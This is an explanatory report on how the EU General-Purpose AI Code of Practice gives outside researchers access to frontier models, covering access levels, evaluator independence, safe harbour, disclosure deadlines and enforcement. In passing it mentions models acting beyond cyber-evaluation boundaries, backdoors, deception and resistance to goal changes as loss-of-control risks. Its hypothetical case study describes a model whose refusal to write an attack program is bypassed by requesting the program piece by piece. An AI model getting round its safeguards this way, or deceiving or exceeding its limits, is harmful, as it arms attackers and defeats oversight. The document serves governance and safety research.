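# Research access to frontier AI models as a regulatory commitment

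## What research access to a frontier model is

Research access to a frontier AI model is the ability of people outside the company that built the model to study how it behaves and works. A handful of companies build the most capable models and disclose little about them, so outsiders need those companies' cooperation to see more than a paying customer can. Some companies offer it by choice, through programmes for academics or agreements with specialist testers. Governments have started to ask for research access too, including in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Developers may sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

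A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Regulators more often use a proxy such as computing power, because it is easier to administer.

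The core of a model is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run, inspect and retrain the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some developers let anyone download their weights, but most frontier models are closed. Outsiders reach closed models through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Researchers can also use an API to automate their work, for example by asking the same question ten thousand times. Many recent models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often hide or summarise it. This text is not the model's internal computation, but it can help a tester tell whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it refused.

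### Model access, information and time

The Code refers to "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the word. To fill this gap, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three aspects: what the outsider can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the outsider has. The paper is for evaluators who look for dangerous abilities before release, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but the three aspects matter to any researcher.

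The most basic form of model access is black-box access, where the researcher sends inputs and sees only outputs. Much research needs only this. To test whether a model judges job applicants by their names, for example, a researcher can submit one CV several thousand times under different names and count the recommendations each name receives. The count measures the bias for those inputs, but it does not explain the bias or show how the model would respond to other inputs. According to Charnock and colleagues, black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a particular behaviour.

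Grey-box access adds partial information about a model's inner workings. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A black-box user sees only the token produced. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening its reply with a certain word, that user needs a thousand attempts on average to see the word once, while a researcher who can read the token probabilities learns the chance from a single attempt. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the researcher's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning is further training, which a safety researcher can use to remove a model's refusals and better estimate the most harm it could help with.

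With white-box access, a researcher can reach everything: the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input) and the gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the result). Researchers commonly use this access to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell from the activations whether the model is producing a true statement or a false one. If the probe also works on fresh examples, the activations contain some information about the difference, even if the model's text doesn't show it. A developer can offer such tools through an API without handing over the weights, and Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, note that a researcher may be able to train a probe without viewing the activation values. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box work to give the most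 accurate results, though they judged that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model.

Papers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to the chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also add their own category, "outside-the-box", for training data, source code, internal documents and helpful-only versions (versions not trained to refuse harmful requests). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs and instructions but not to the model's internals. Researchers therefore cannot learn much about what a developer is offering from the label "grey-box access" alone.

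The second aspect is information, which Charnock and colleagues divide into training data, the set-up in which the model runs, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Without this information, a researcher can misinterpret the behaviour they observe. Bucknall and Trager describe an author whose observations of a model's odd behaviour held up, but who wrongly attributed it to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The author learned after publication that the developer had never used that method on the model.

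The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less mostly catch obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to build new tests or rerun the ones that broke. Independent researchers usually start after release and need the model to stay available and unchanged until they have finished their work and others have checked it. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommended that developers keep old versions running after newer ones appear.

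Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into levels and match each level to one of the standards the Code uses to define "appropriate". Each level includes the one before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, with the chain of thought, a helpful-only version and versions from earlier in training | Token probabilities; fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective |
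| Information | Standing instructions to the model; topics in and left out of the training data; safeguards | Detailed account of the developer's test methods | Make-up of the training data; full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

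The match is their own interpretation, based partly on the Code's Measure 3.5 on monitoring after release. Even the lowest level gives an evaluator far more access than a customer gets. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators still had only the access ordinary users get, so few had what the table calls "best practice". The scheme also leaves out the cost of access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) lists subsidised access alongside earlier and deeper access, and a doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that running enough queries for statistically significant results gets expensive without free credits.

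### Four kinds of outsider

The value of research access depends on who receives it and on what terms. Independent researchers choose their own questions. A university, a funder or the researcher pays for the work, and the researcher can publish freely unless the terms of access forbid it. Special access reduces this freedom. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) described developers as gatekeepers of their own researcher programmes who can favour projects that suit their priorities or threaten their business less. Bucknall and Trager, who want developers to share confidential details with trusted researchers, concede that this could restrict what those researchers publish.

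A contracted evaluator tests a model under an agreement with its developer. The developer normally picks the area of risk, and the evaluator may pick the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, for example, describes outside teams that apply their own methods to a particular capability. Philanthropy, developers, or both fund the work. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model time from them, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Evaluators have the least power over publication. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to call these tests audits because it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By May 2026 it had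 better terms. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, but each company still approved which non-public evidence could appear.

An auditor checks a company against something fixed in advance. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as using deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to evaluate their systems and practices against standards. Most of the auditor's questions therefore come from those claims and standards, though the auditor should be free to widen the scope as problems emerge. In finance, the audited company usually pays the auditor, which Brundage and colleagues think invites rubber-stamping. They discuss payment by insurers, by a pool that a regulator runs or by an industry levy, but see too little evidence to recommend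 any of these yet. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would read the full report, and the public would read a summary or a redacted version. As of December 2025, they judged that auditing in this sense did not exist, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of its lowest grade.

A government inspector investigates questions set by a public mandate, is funded by taxpayers, and publishes as far as official policy and secrecy allow. The nearest existing bodies are institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI. The institute's American counterpart tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so its access depends on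 developers' consent. Official status does not guarantee deep access either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard example of a black-box investigator. Government testers also differ in how much they publish. Brundage and colleagues single out the British institute for publishing a relatively large amount. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to disclose as much as possible by default, and enough for others to repeat the work where feasible.

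### Research on a model and research with one

All four of these outsiders study the model itself, but many more scientists use one as an instrument. A chemist who asks a model to propose ways of making a compound is doing chemistry with it, while a computer scientist who counts how many of the proposed steps are made up is doing research on it. The chemist wants the strongest model the laboratory can afford, with few needless refusals, and has little use for activations. The computer scientist may want the internals, and may learn more from a series of older or smaller versions than from the best one. The two kinds of work overlap, since researchers who study one model often use another to write the test questions or sort the answers. But a developer has different reasons for refusing each kind. Research on a model can expose its faults, whereas a scientist doing research with one may be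 after a result that the developer's own teams want.

### Why researchers want access and why developers hold back

Researchers want access partly to replicate the results developers report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the large developers' industry body, acknowledges that replication often reveals coding errors, biased scoring or results that depend on small changes of wording. Researchers also want evaluations to be independent of developers. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, an account of a workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence objected to a practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". With suitable access, outsiders can also pursue questions that no developer thought of. Seven of the twelve researchers whom Bucknall and Trager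 interviewed, all of them academics, said lack of such access was often the main factor in whether a project went ahead. Of the 66 safety papers the pair also examined, 44 were on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or interpretability (explaining their inner workings). None of these 44 relied on an API alone; the researchers had built the model themselves or used one with open weights. The sample dates from 2023 and started from AI companies' publications, so it overstates industry's share of the field, but it shows which questions researchers could not pursue using closed models.

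Developers are reluctant to grant access for several reasons. The theft of a model's weights cannot be undone. A helpful-only version could help a malicious tester carry out a cyberattack, and notes on how to defeat a safeguard are dangerous if they leak. Even limited access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. Outputs alone can help a rival train a copy, a practice known as distillation. Providing access also takes staff time and can delay releases. Recent events lend some support to the security concerns. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the boundaries set for cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners; some evaluations of this kind deliberately lower the safeguards. METR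 reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its systems, though the key was for public models and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements. Some evaluators already work this way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such measures suit a small organisation with a standing relationship to the developer, but they are much harder to extend to several hundred academics whom the developer has never met and who have the most freedom to choose their research questions.

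### Promise, code and law

Developers have reasons to refuse access, so it matters what holds them to an offer of it. A voluntary promise rests mainly on the company's reputation. For example, Canada's 2023 voluntary code on generative AI included a commitment to third-party audits before release, but a developer that skipped the audit would have broken its promise without breaking any law. A company can also end its own research access programme whenever it likes.

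A law binds every developer within its scope, and an authority can punish those who break it. The AI Act imposes legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. According to Hurel and colleagues, these duties include evaluations for dangerous capabilities, adversarial testing and risk assessment.

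The Code of Practice falls between the two. Signing is voluntary, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues named Meta and the Chinese developers as notable non-signatories. Developers have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign, but signing gives them a recognised way to show compliance, which they would otherwise have to show by other means. A signatory that ignores one of the Code's commitments therefore weakens its case with the regulator, a greater risk than a company takes by breaking a bare promise.

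A private agreement can, however, be more useful to a researcher than a regulatory duty. Even if no regulator enforces it, the agreement can specify the model version, the number of free queries and the dates of access. A regulator can enforce a duty to provide "appropriate" access, but a researcher whom a developer turns away may have no standing to do so, and may not even be among those owed access.

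## What the EU Code of Practice promises outside researchers

The Code, drafted by independent experts whom the Commission appointed, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It promises access for outsiders in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) sets out ten commitments, each divided into measures. Most of what concerns researchers is in Measure 3.5, on monitoring a model after its release. Signatories monitor a model to learn whether a risk they judged acceptable has become unacceptable, and they must let outsiders help.

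### The terms of Measure 3.5

Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" adequate free access to its model. An evaluator can be a person or an organisation, so a single professor could qualify. Evaluators must not depend on the signatory for money, operations or management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. A laboratory that lives on a developer's grants might fail this test, although the Code sets no threshold for financial dependence. The glossary doesn't define "adequate". It defines the related word "appropriate" only by purpose, as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Because the Code gives no number, a signatory and researchers could disagree over whether three evaluators are adequate or thirty are needed.

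Evaluators get whichever version on the market is most capable in the area of risk they are studying. If a developer sells one version for programming and another for conversation, someone studying cyberattacks should get the one that is better at cyberattacks. Evaluators also get that version's chains of thought, where these exist, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. A developer that has no helpful-only version does not have to make one. Measure 3.5 does not cover models that a company uses only internally, so METR still needed private agreements to test such models in 2026.

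The signatory can choose to provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware that it supplies, or by publishing the weights, as long as the method is appropriate. An API is usually the cheapest option and exposes the least, so a signatory has good reason to prefer it.

Researchers apply for access, and the signatory must publish suitable criteria for judging their applications. The signatory may set different criteria, numbers of evaluators and security rules for each kind of access. For example, it could admit forty teams to the version on sale and three to the helpful-only version. The Code sets no deadline for decisions and does not require signatories to explain refusals or hear appeals.

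Signatories may store and analyse evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk from the model. They may not train models on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without express permission. This protects the research, because a model trained on a test's questions may memorise the answers, and its score then no longer measures its ability.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or cut off good-faith testers who follow set rules, of a kind that researchers have also proposed in the United States. It holds as long as the evaluators:

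- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory has expressly allowed it;
- do not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and, if they do come across such data, collect only what they need, pass none of it on and delete it as soon as the law allows;
- do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety or security;
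- do not use their findings to threaten the signatory, its users or other companies in the supply chain;
- follow the signatory's published procedure for responsible disclosure, which means telling the developer of a flaw first and publishing after an agreed delay.

A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing an evaluator's account would presumably be technical retaliation. It is less clear whether rejecting the evaluator's next application would count as either. A developer could do that quietly, and researchers who expect to need access again may soften their conclusions. The safe harbour also appears to cover only evaluators the signatory has admitted. A researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary paid account remains subject to the terms of service.

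The Code is more precise about publication. A signatory's disclosure procedure may not let it delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Other grounds are allowed, and the Code does not cap the extra delay or appoint anyone to decide whether it is justified. These terms are still better than those many evaluators have had under private agreements, some of which gave them no right to publish.

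### Deeper access before release

Samwald and colleagues wrote separate rules for the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before releasing a model. Appendix 3.5 requires the signatory to involve outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators should receive. The signatory must repeat the assessment if something later undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

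| | Measure 3.5: monitoring after release | Appendices 3.4 and 3.5: full risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, raw output scores, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | None specified | Standing instructions to the model, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate |
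| Time | None specified | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most |
| Resources | Free access | Adequate computing power, staff and engineering support |
| Qualifications | Criteria that the signatory publishes | Expertise in the risk and in testing models, secure handling of information, and a confidentiality agreement where needed |
| Evaluators' test data | Signatory may analyse results to assess and reduce systemic risk | Signatory needs permission to store or analyse inputs and outputs |
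| Publication | Delay of up to 30 business days, with an exception | No fixed limit on delay |
| Retaliation | Forbidden if the five conditions hold | No specific protection |

The people with the clearest right to publish therefore get shallower access. Training a probe on a model's activations requires the access described in Appendix 3.4, which a signatory owes only to the evaluators it engages for its own assessment. Those evaluators have no guarantee that they can publish within six weeks. Signatories must pass any available external reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In doing so, they must leave evaluators in control of publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

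The qualifications in Appendix 3.4 would not exclude academics. For evaluation teams in general, its examples of suitable expertise are a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, and three years of relevant work. Many university groups would find the information security requirement harder to meet. A signatory that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without outside evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It could show that it had searched by, for example, keeping a public call open for 20 business days.

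The AI Office also learns more about evaluators who work before release than about researchers who apply under Measure 3.5. Each signatory must send it a Model Report describing the access these evaluators had and why the signatory chose them. The report has no matching entry for researchers who apply under Measure 3.5, so the office will not routinely see how many applied or how many the signatory turned away. It can ask, because signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment.

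### Security duties that pull the other way

Signatories promise to protect their models as well as share them. Their security must account for insiders and outside attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These duties last until the developer publishes or deletes the weights, so they cover models sold through an API.

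Appendix 4 requires signatories to protect model weights. They must keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights, and run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to them. They must authorise only the people and software that need access, review these permissions at least every six months, and limit how many people can reach the weights through less protected interfaces. They must also make it harder for an attacker to extract the weights through an interface, for example by limiting the rate of outputs.

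Each of these protections makes some research harder. A signatory that must limit how many people can access the weights has a reason to admit few white-box researchers. A cap on outputs slows a team that needs a hundred thousand answers. Black-box research conflicts much less with these protections, since a researcher who uses the same API as millions of customers adds little to the risk of theft.

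The Code of Practice does not let outside evaluators' access under Appendix 3.5 override the background checks in Appendix 4, so an evaluator who would handle the weights may have to pass one. It leaves other conflicts between access and security to signatories, which must weigh the security risk of deeper access and add suitable protections. A signatory cannot easily argue that Appendix 4 makes such access impossible, because it may replace most of the listed protections with others that achieve the same aim. For example, it could let researchers run experiments on its own machines without copying the weights.

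### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory does not have to provide access under Measure 3.5, or involve outsiders before release, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have passed the Code's full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication can be used as the reference without that assessment. In either case, the signatory must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

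Suppose a developer's flagship model has passed the assessment, and the developer then releases a smaller, cheaper one. The smaller model is exempt for cyberattack risk if it meets three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way the model could contribute to an attack. Second, the model scores no higher than the flagship on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so the same model might be exempt for cyberattacks but covered for manipulation. The developer must justify the exemption to the AI Office. If the flagship later loses its status as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or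 apply the Code in full.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the exemption as applying where "equivalently safe models are made available", but a signatory does not have to offer researchers a substitute. It can simply leave the exempt model out.

The exemption spares developers from repeating expensive tests on weaker models. But it depends on what the developer already knows, and one reason to admit outsiders is to find differences the developer has missed. It also excludes some of the models researchers most want. For example, a team studying how deception changes with a model's size needs the small models as well as the flagship. The Code also does not require signatories to keep old versions running so that others can repeat an experiment, since monitoring under Measure 3.5 ends when the developer withdraws a model from the market.

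### How far the Code covers open research

Measure 3.5 does mention independent researchers who choose their own questions. The eighth of its eleven example methods of monitoring a model is to support the scientific study of the model with academia, civil society, regulators or independent researchers. The others include user feedback, bug bounties and public leaderboards. Signatories must take the list into account but do not have to use every method, so a developer that funds no science can still follow the Code. In the preamble, signatories recognise the importance of collaboration between developers, researchers and regulators, but they do not promise any particular access.

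The firm duty to provide access applies to independent external evaluators and is meant to help monitor systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim to assess and mitigate that risk. A linguist studying how a model handles irony therefore has no claim to access, and neither does a chemist who wants to use the model for research.

Systemic risk still covers a good deal of safety research. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code's description of loss of control includes deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and misalignment with human intent, all central subjects of alignment research. A team studying deception in models would therefore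 have a strong case for admission. But the access it received might not be enough, because a signatory can meet Measure 3.5 through an API, and none of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample relied on an API alone. Chains of thought and a helpful-only version of the model would help the team, but they cannot replace activations.

### A team that finds a flaw

Suppose a university team that takes no money from a signatory wants to test whether the signatory's newest model helps attackers break into computer networks. The team applies under the developer's published criteria on 4 January 2027, and the developer accepts it on 18 January. This example assumes a two-week wait, but the Code would also allow three months. The team receives free API access to the most capable version on the market and to its chains of thought. It also gets access to the helpful-only version, but must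 use that from a secure computer.

Over the next three weeks, the team finds that the model refuses to write a working attack program when asked outright, but will write one piece by piece over a long conversation. In the chain of thought, the model treats each piece as an ordinary programming task. The helpful-only version writes the whole program at once, so the ordinary version refuses because of its safeguards rather than a lack of ability, and the long conversation bypasses those safeguards.

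The team reports the flaw on Monday 8 February. Ignoring public holidays, the 30 business days end on Monday 22 March. Until then, the developer can delay publication while it works on a fix. The team publishes on 23 March, and the developer may not sue the team or close its account for doing so.

The case is harder if the developer replies that the repair will take until June and that criminals could copy the method in the meantime. The Code gives this as its example of a reason for longer delay. The developer's argument is strong if the paper prints the exact prompts, but weaker if the team offers to publish only how often the attack worked. If they still disagree, the Code provides no one to settle the dispute. A team that publishes anyway risks losing its protection from retaliation, which depends on following the disclosure procedure.

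If the developer had rejected the application, the team could have complained to the AI Office. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese report on the start of enforcement, notes that Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation report a suspected breach that falls within the office's exclusive powers. A single refusal would be weak evidence of a breach, because the developer has to give access only to an adequate number of evaluators and may already have done so.

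### A team that studies dialect bias

A second team at the same university wants to know whether the model discriminates by dialect. It plans to submit pairs of otherwise identical job applications, one in standard German and one in Bavarian, and count how often the model recommends each applicant. The team can rely on Measure 3.5 only if the developer has identified discrimination as a systemic risk of this model.

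The Code requires every signatory to assess four specified risks, which do not include discrimination, and to look for others. Its examples of these include risks to non-discrimination, and it lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination but can still conclude that the risk is not systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

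The team can make a reasonable case on impact and scale, since employers in many countries could use the same model to screen applicants. Specificity is harder to show, because if much weaker models have the same bias, the developer can argue that it has little to do with advanced capabilities. The team might answer that employers would trust only the most capable models with hiring, so the harm does depend on those capabilities. The Code does not settle which argument should win, and the developer makes the first judgement.

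If the developer accepts that the risk is systemic, the team can apply on the same terms as the one studying cyberattacks. If not, the developer can turn the team away without breaking Measure 3.5. The team could still run its experiment through a paid account, because counting recommendations needs only black-box access. It would probably not see the full chain of thought, and it would have no safe harbour if the developer decided the test broke its terms of service, but it would not have to follow the Code's disclosure procedure.

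The team's results could still affect what the developer does. When signatories compile their list of possible systemic risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. If the team persuaded either body that dialect bias was a serious problem, the developer would have to consider the evidence the next time it compiled the list.

### The Code's legal force

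Article 55 of the AI Act, which underlies the Code, sets the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk, such as reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. It does not itself give outside researchers a right of access. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell out how developers can meet such duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

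The Code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. A breach of Measure 3.5 does not automatically breach the Act either. The Commission would have to connect the missing access to one of the duties in Article 55. It has already suggested a connection in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the results of a workshop and describes outside evaluators as a key element of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A signatory that gave no outside evaluators access would have trouble explaining how it met that duty.

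As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so Measure 3.5 applies to it too. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. Probably far fewer companies owe researchers access than have signed, because the Commission expects the chapter to concern only a few developers of the most advanced models.

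The Code also affects developers that have not signed it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these developers' alternative ways of complying. A non-signatory that gave outsiders no access might therefore have to explain what it did instead, but a researcher could not hold it to the 30-day limit or the ban on retaliation.

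The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

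The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). With so few people, the office may well give a rejected research application less attention than a dangerous model.

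In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power, because developers still partly decide what compliance and safety mean. A larger staff would not solve this problem. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. For Measure 3.5, this might mean that each signatory publishes how many evaluators it considers adequate, and why.

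The Commission has started to produce guidance, although little of it deals with research access. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The work closest to Measure 3.5 is a July 2026 workshop, where the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Such scores could make it harder for developers to choose weak or friendly evaluators, but a system that rewarded a long record of testing frontier models could shut out university teams that have never had the access needed to build such a record. The office published its response in October and said that its views may change.

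In January 2027 the AI Office will hold another workshop, on evaluators who work inside a developer and have access like an employee's. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include what these evaluators should be allowed to publish, on what grounds a developer might redact or delay their findings, and for how long.

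## How the EU promise changed between drafts

The Code's authors put out three drafts for comment before the final version of July 2025. The first appeared on 14 November 2024 with two weeks for comments, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, by the count in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The promise of access did not simply shrink along the way. The second draft had the most generous wording, but some of the terms that help researchers most came later. (The drafts call outside testers "assessors", and the final Code calls them "evaluators".)

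### From a suggestion to a measure

The first draft did little more than suggest research access. Under Sub-Measure 17.2, signatories were to enable "meaningful independent testing" after release, "as appropriate". This could include letting independent researchers study a model's "risks, limitations, and properties", for example by giving them enough access and resources and assuring them that legitimate research would not bring retaliation. No later version described the purpose of access so broadly. The dialect bias study would have fitted that purpose without its team arguing that discrimination is a systemic risk, but the team could not have insisted on access, because the draft only gave examples of what a developer might do.

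The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) turned the suggestion into Measure 16.2. Signatories would ensure "sufficient exploratory assessment" of their models by outsiders after release, to find and reduce systemic risks. Developers of closed models would also create a safe harbour that included "secure and non-restrictive access" to released models. The access was more limited than that phrase suggests, because it depended on rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse and covered only the models on sale. Evaluators therefore had no claim to a helpful-only version. Signatories could not restrict publication of findings that followed a responsible disclosure framework, and they would include any reports they received from evaluators in the Model Report for the AI Office.

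The drafters proposed six indicators of whether a signatory was carrying out the measure:

- it has published its access protocols, including rules of engagement and principles for disclosure;
- it runs bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, with payment in money or computing time;
- evaluators get access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances;
- evaluators may publish after a 60-day notice period, if they follow the disclosure framework;
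- the Model Report includes all independent test results;
- a safe harbour policy protects evaluators who act in good faith from legal or financial consequences.

These indicators were not clearly binding. The drafters called them preliminary, and later explained that some stakeholders had wrongly read indicators elsewhere in the draft as compulsory. Keeping a researcher waiting past day 30 would have missed a target but not necessarily breached the Code.

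Measure 10.9 covered deeper access for evaluators inside and outside the company. Signatories would be "working towards" giving more of them grey-box and white-box access, after weighing the costs and benefits for the model's security. A developer that went from one white-box evaluator to two could have claimed to be working towards this. Measure 16.1, on assessment before release, was firmer about independence. It required outside assessment only if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. But evaluators who tested models under this measure could have reported their results independently, with guarantees against retaliation that expressly included cuts to their access.

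The drafters said they had tried to clarify the first draft's measure on access after release because few respondents had objected to it. Respondents had seen only the vaguer version, so the small number of objections is weak evidence of support for "non-restrictive access". Developers had objected strongly to the first draft's measure on testing before release, which they feared would become a system of official pre-approval. They had less reason to oppose that draft's access measure, which let them decide what was appropriate.

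### Firmer terms in the third draft

Stakeholders objected to the phrase "non-restrictive access" in an earlier draft. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped the phrase and explained that API access was enough, and that developers could set stricter criteria for more sensitive models.

The measure that replaced it, II.11.2, was in several ways more useful to researchers than a promise of non-restrictive access whose limits the developer would write. Each signatory would run a research programme with API access to the models it sold and to models "without certain mitigations", such as helpful-only models or base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). It would give free API credits for non-commercial research on systemic risks, and it would not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without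 their express permission. The safe harbour now had four stated conditions, and the disclosure procedure could delay publication by at most 30 days, unless the findings would significantly increase systemic risk.

The team would have lost the 30-day deadline for being granted access. The drafters removed every indicator from the Code, and they wrote in several notes that the indicators were vulnerable to specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a target while missing its purpose. That is a fair criticism of a target such as the second draft's 10% of research hours for exploratory safety work, because a company can relabel hours, but it is a poor reason to drop the access deadline. A developer could game the deadline too, by granting very restricted access on day 29, but applicants would at least know when an answer was overdue. The drafters did not mention the deadline in their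 note on Measure II.11.2.

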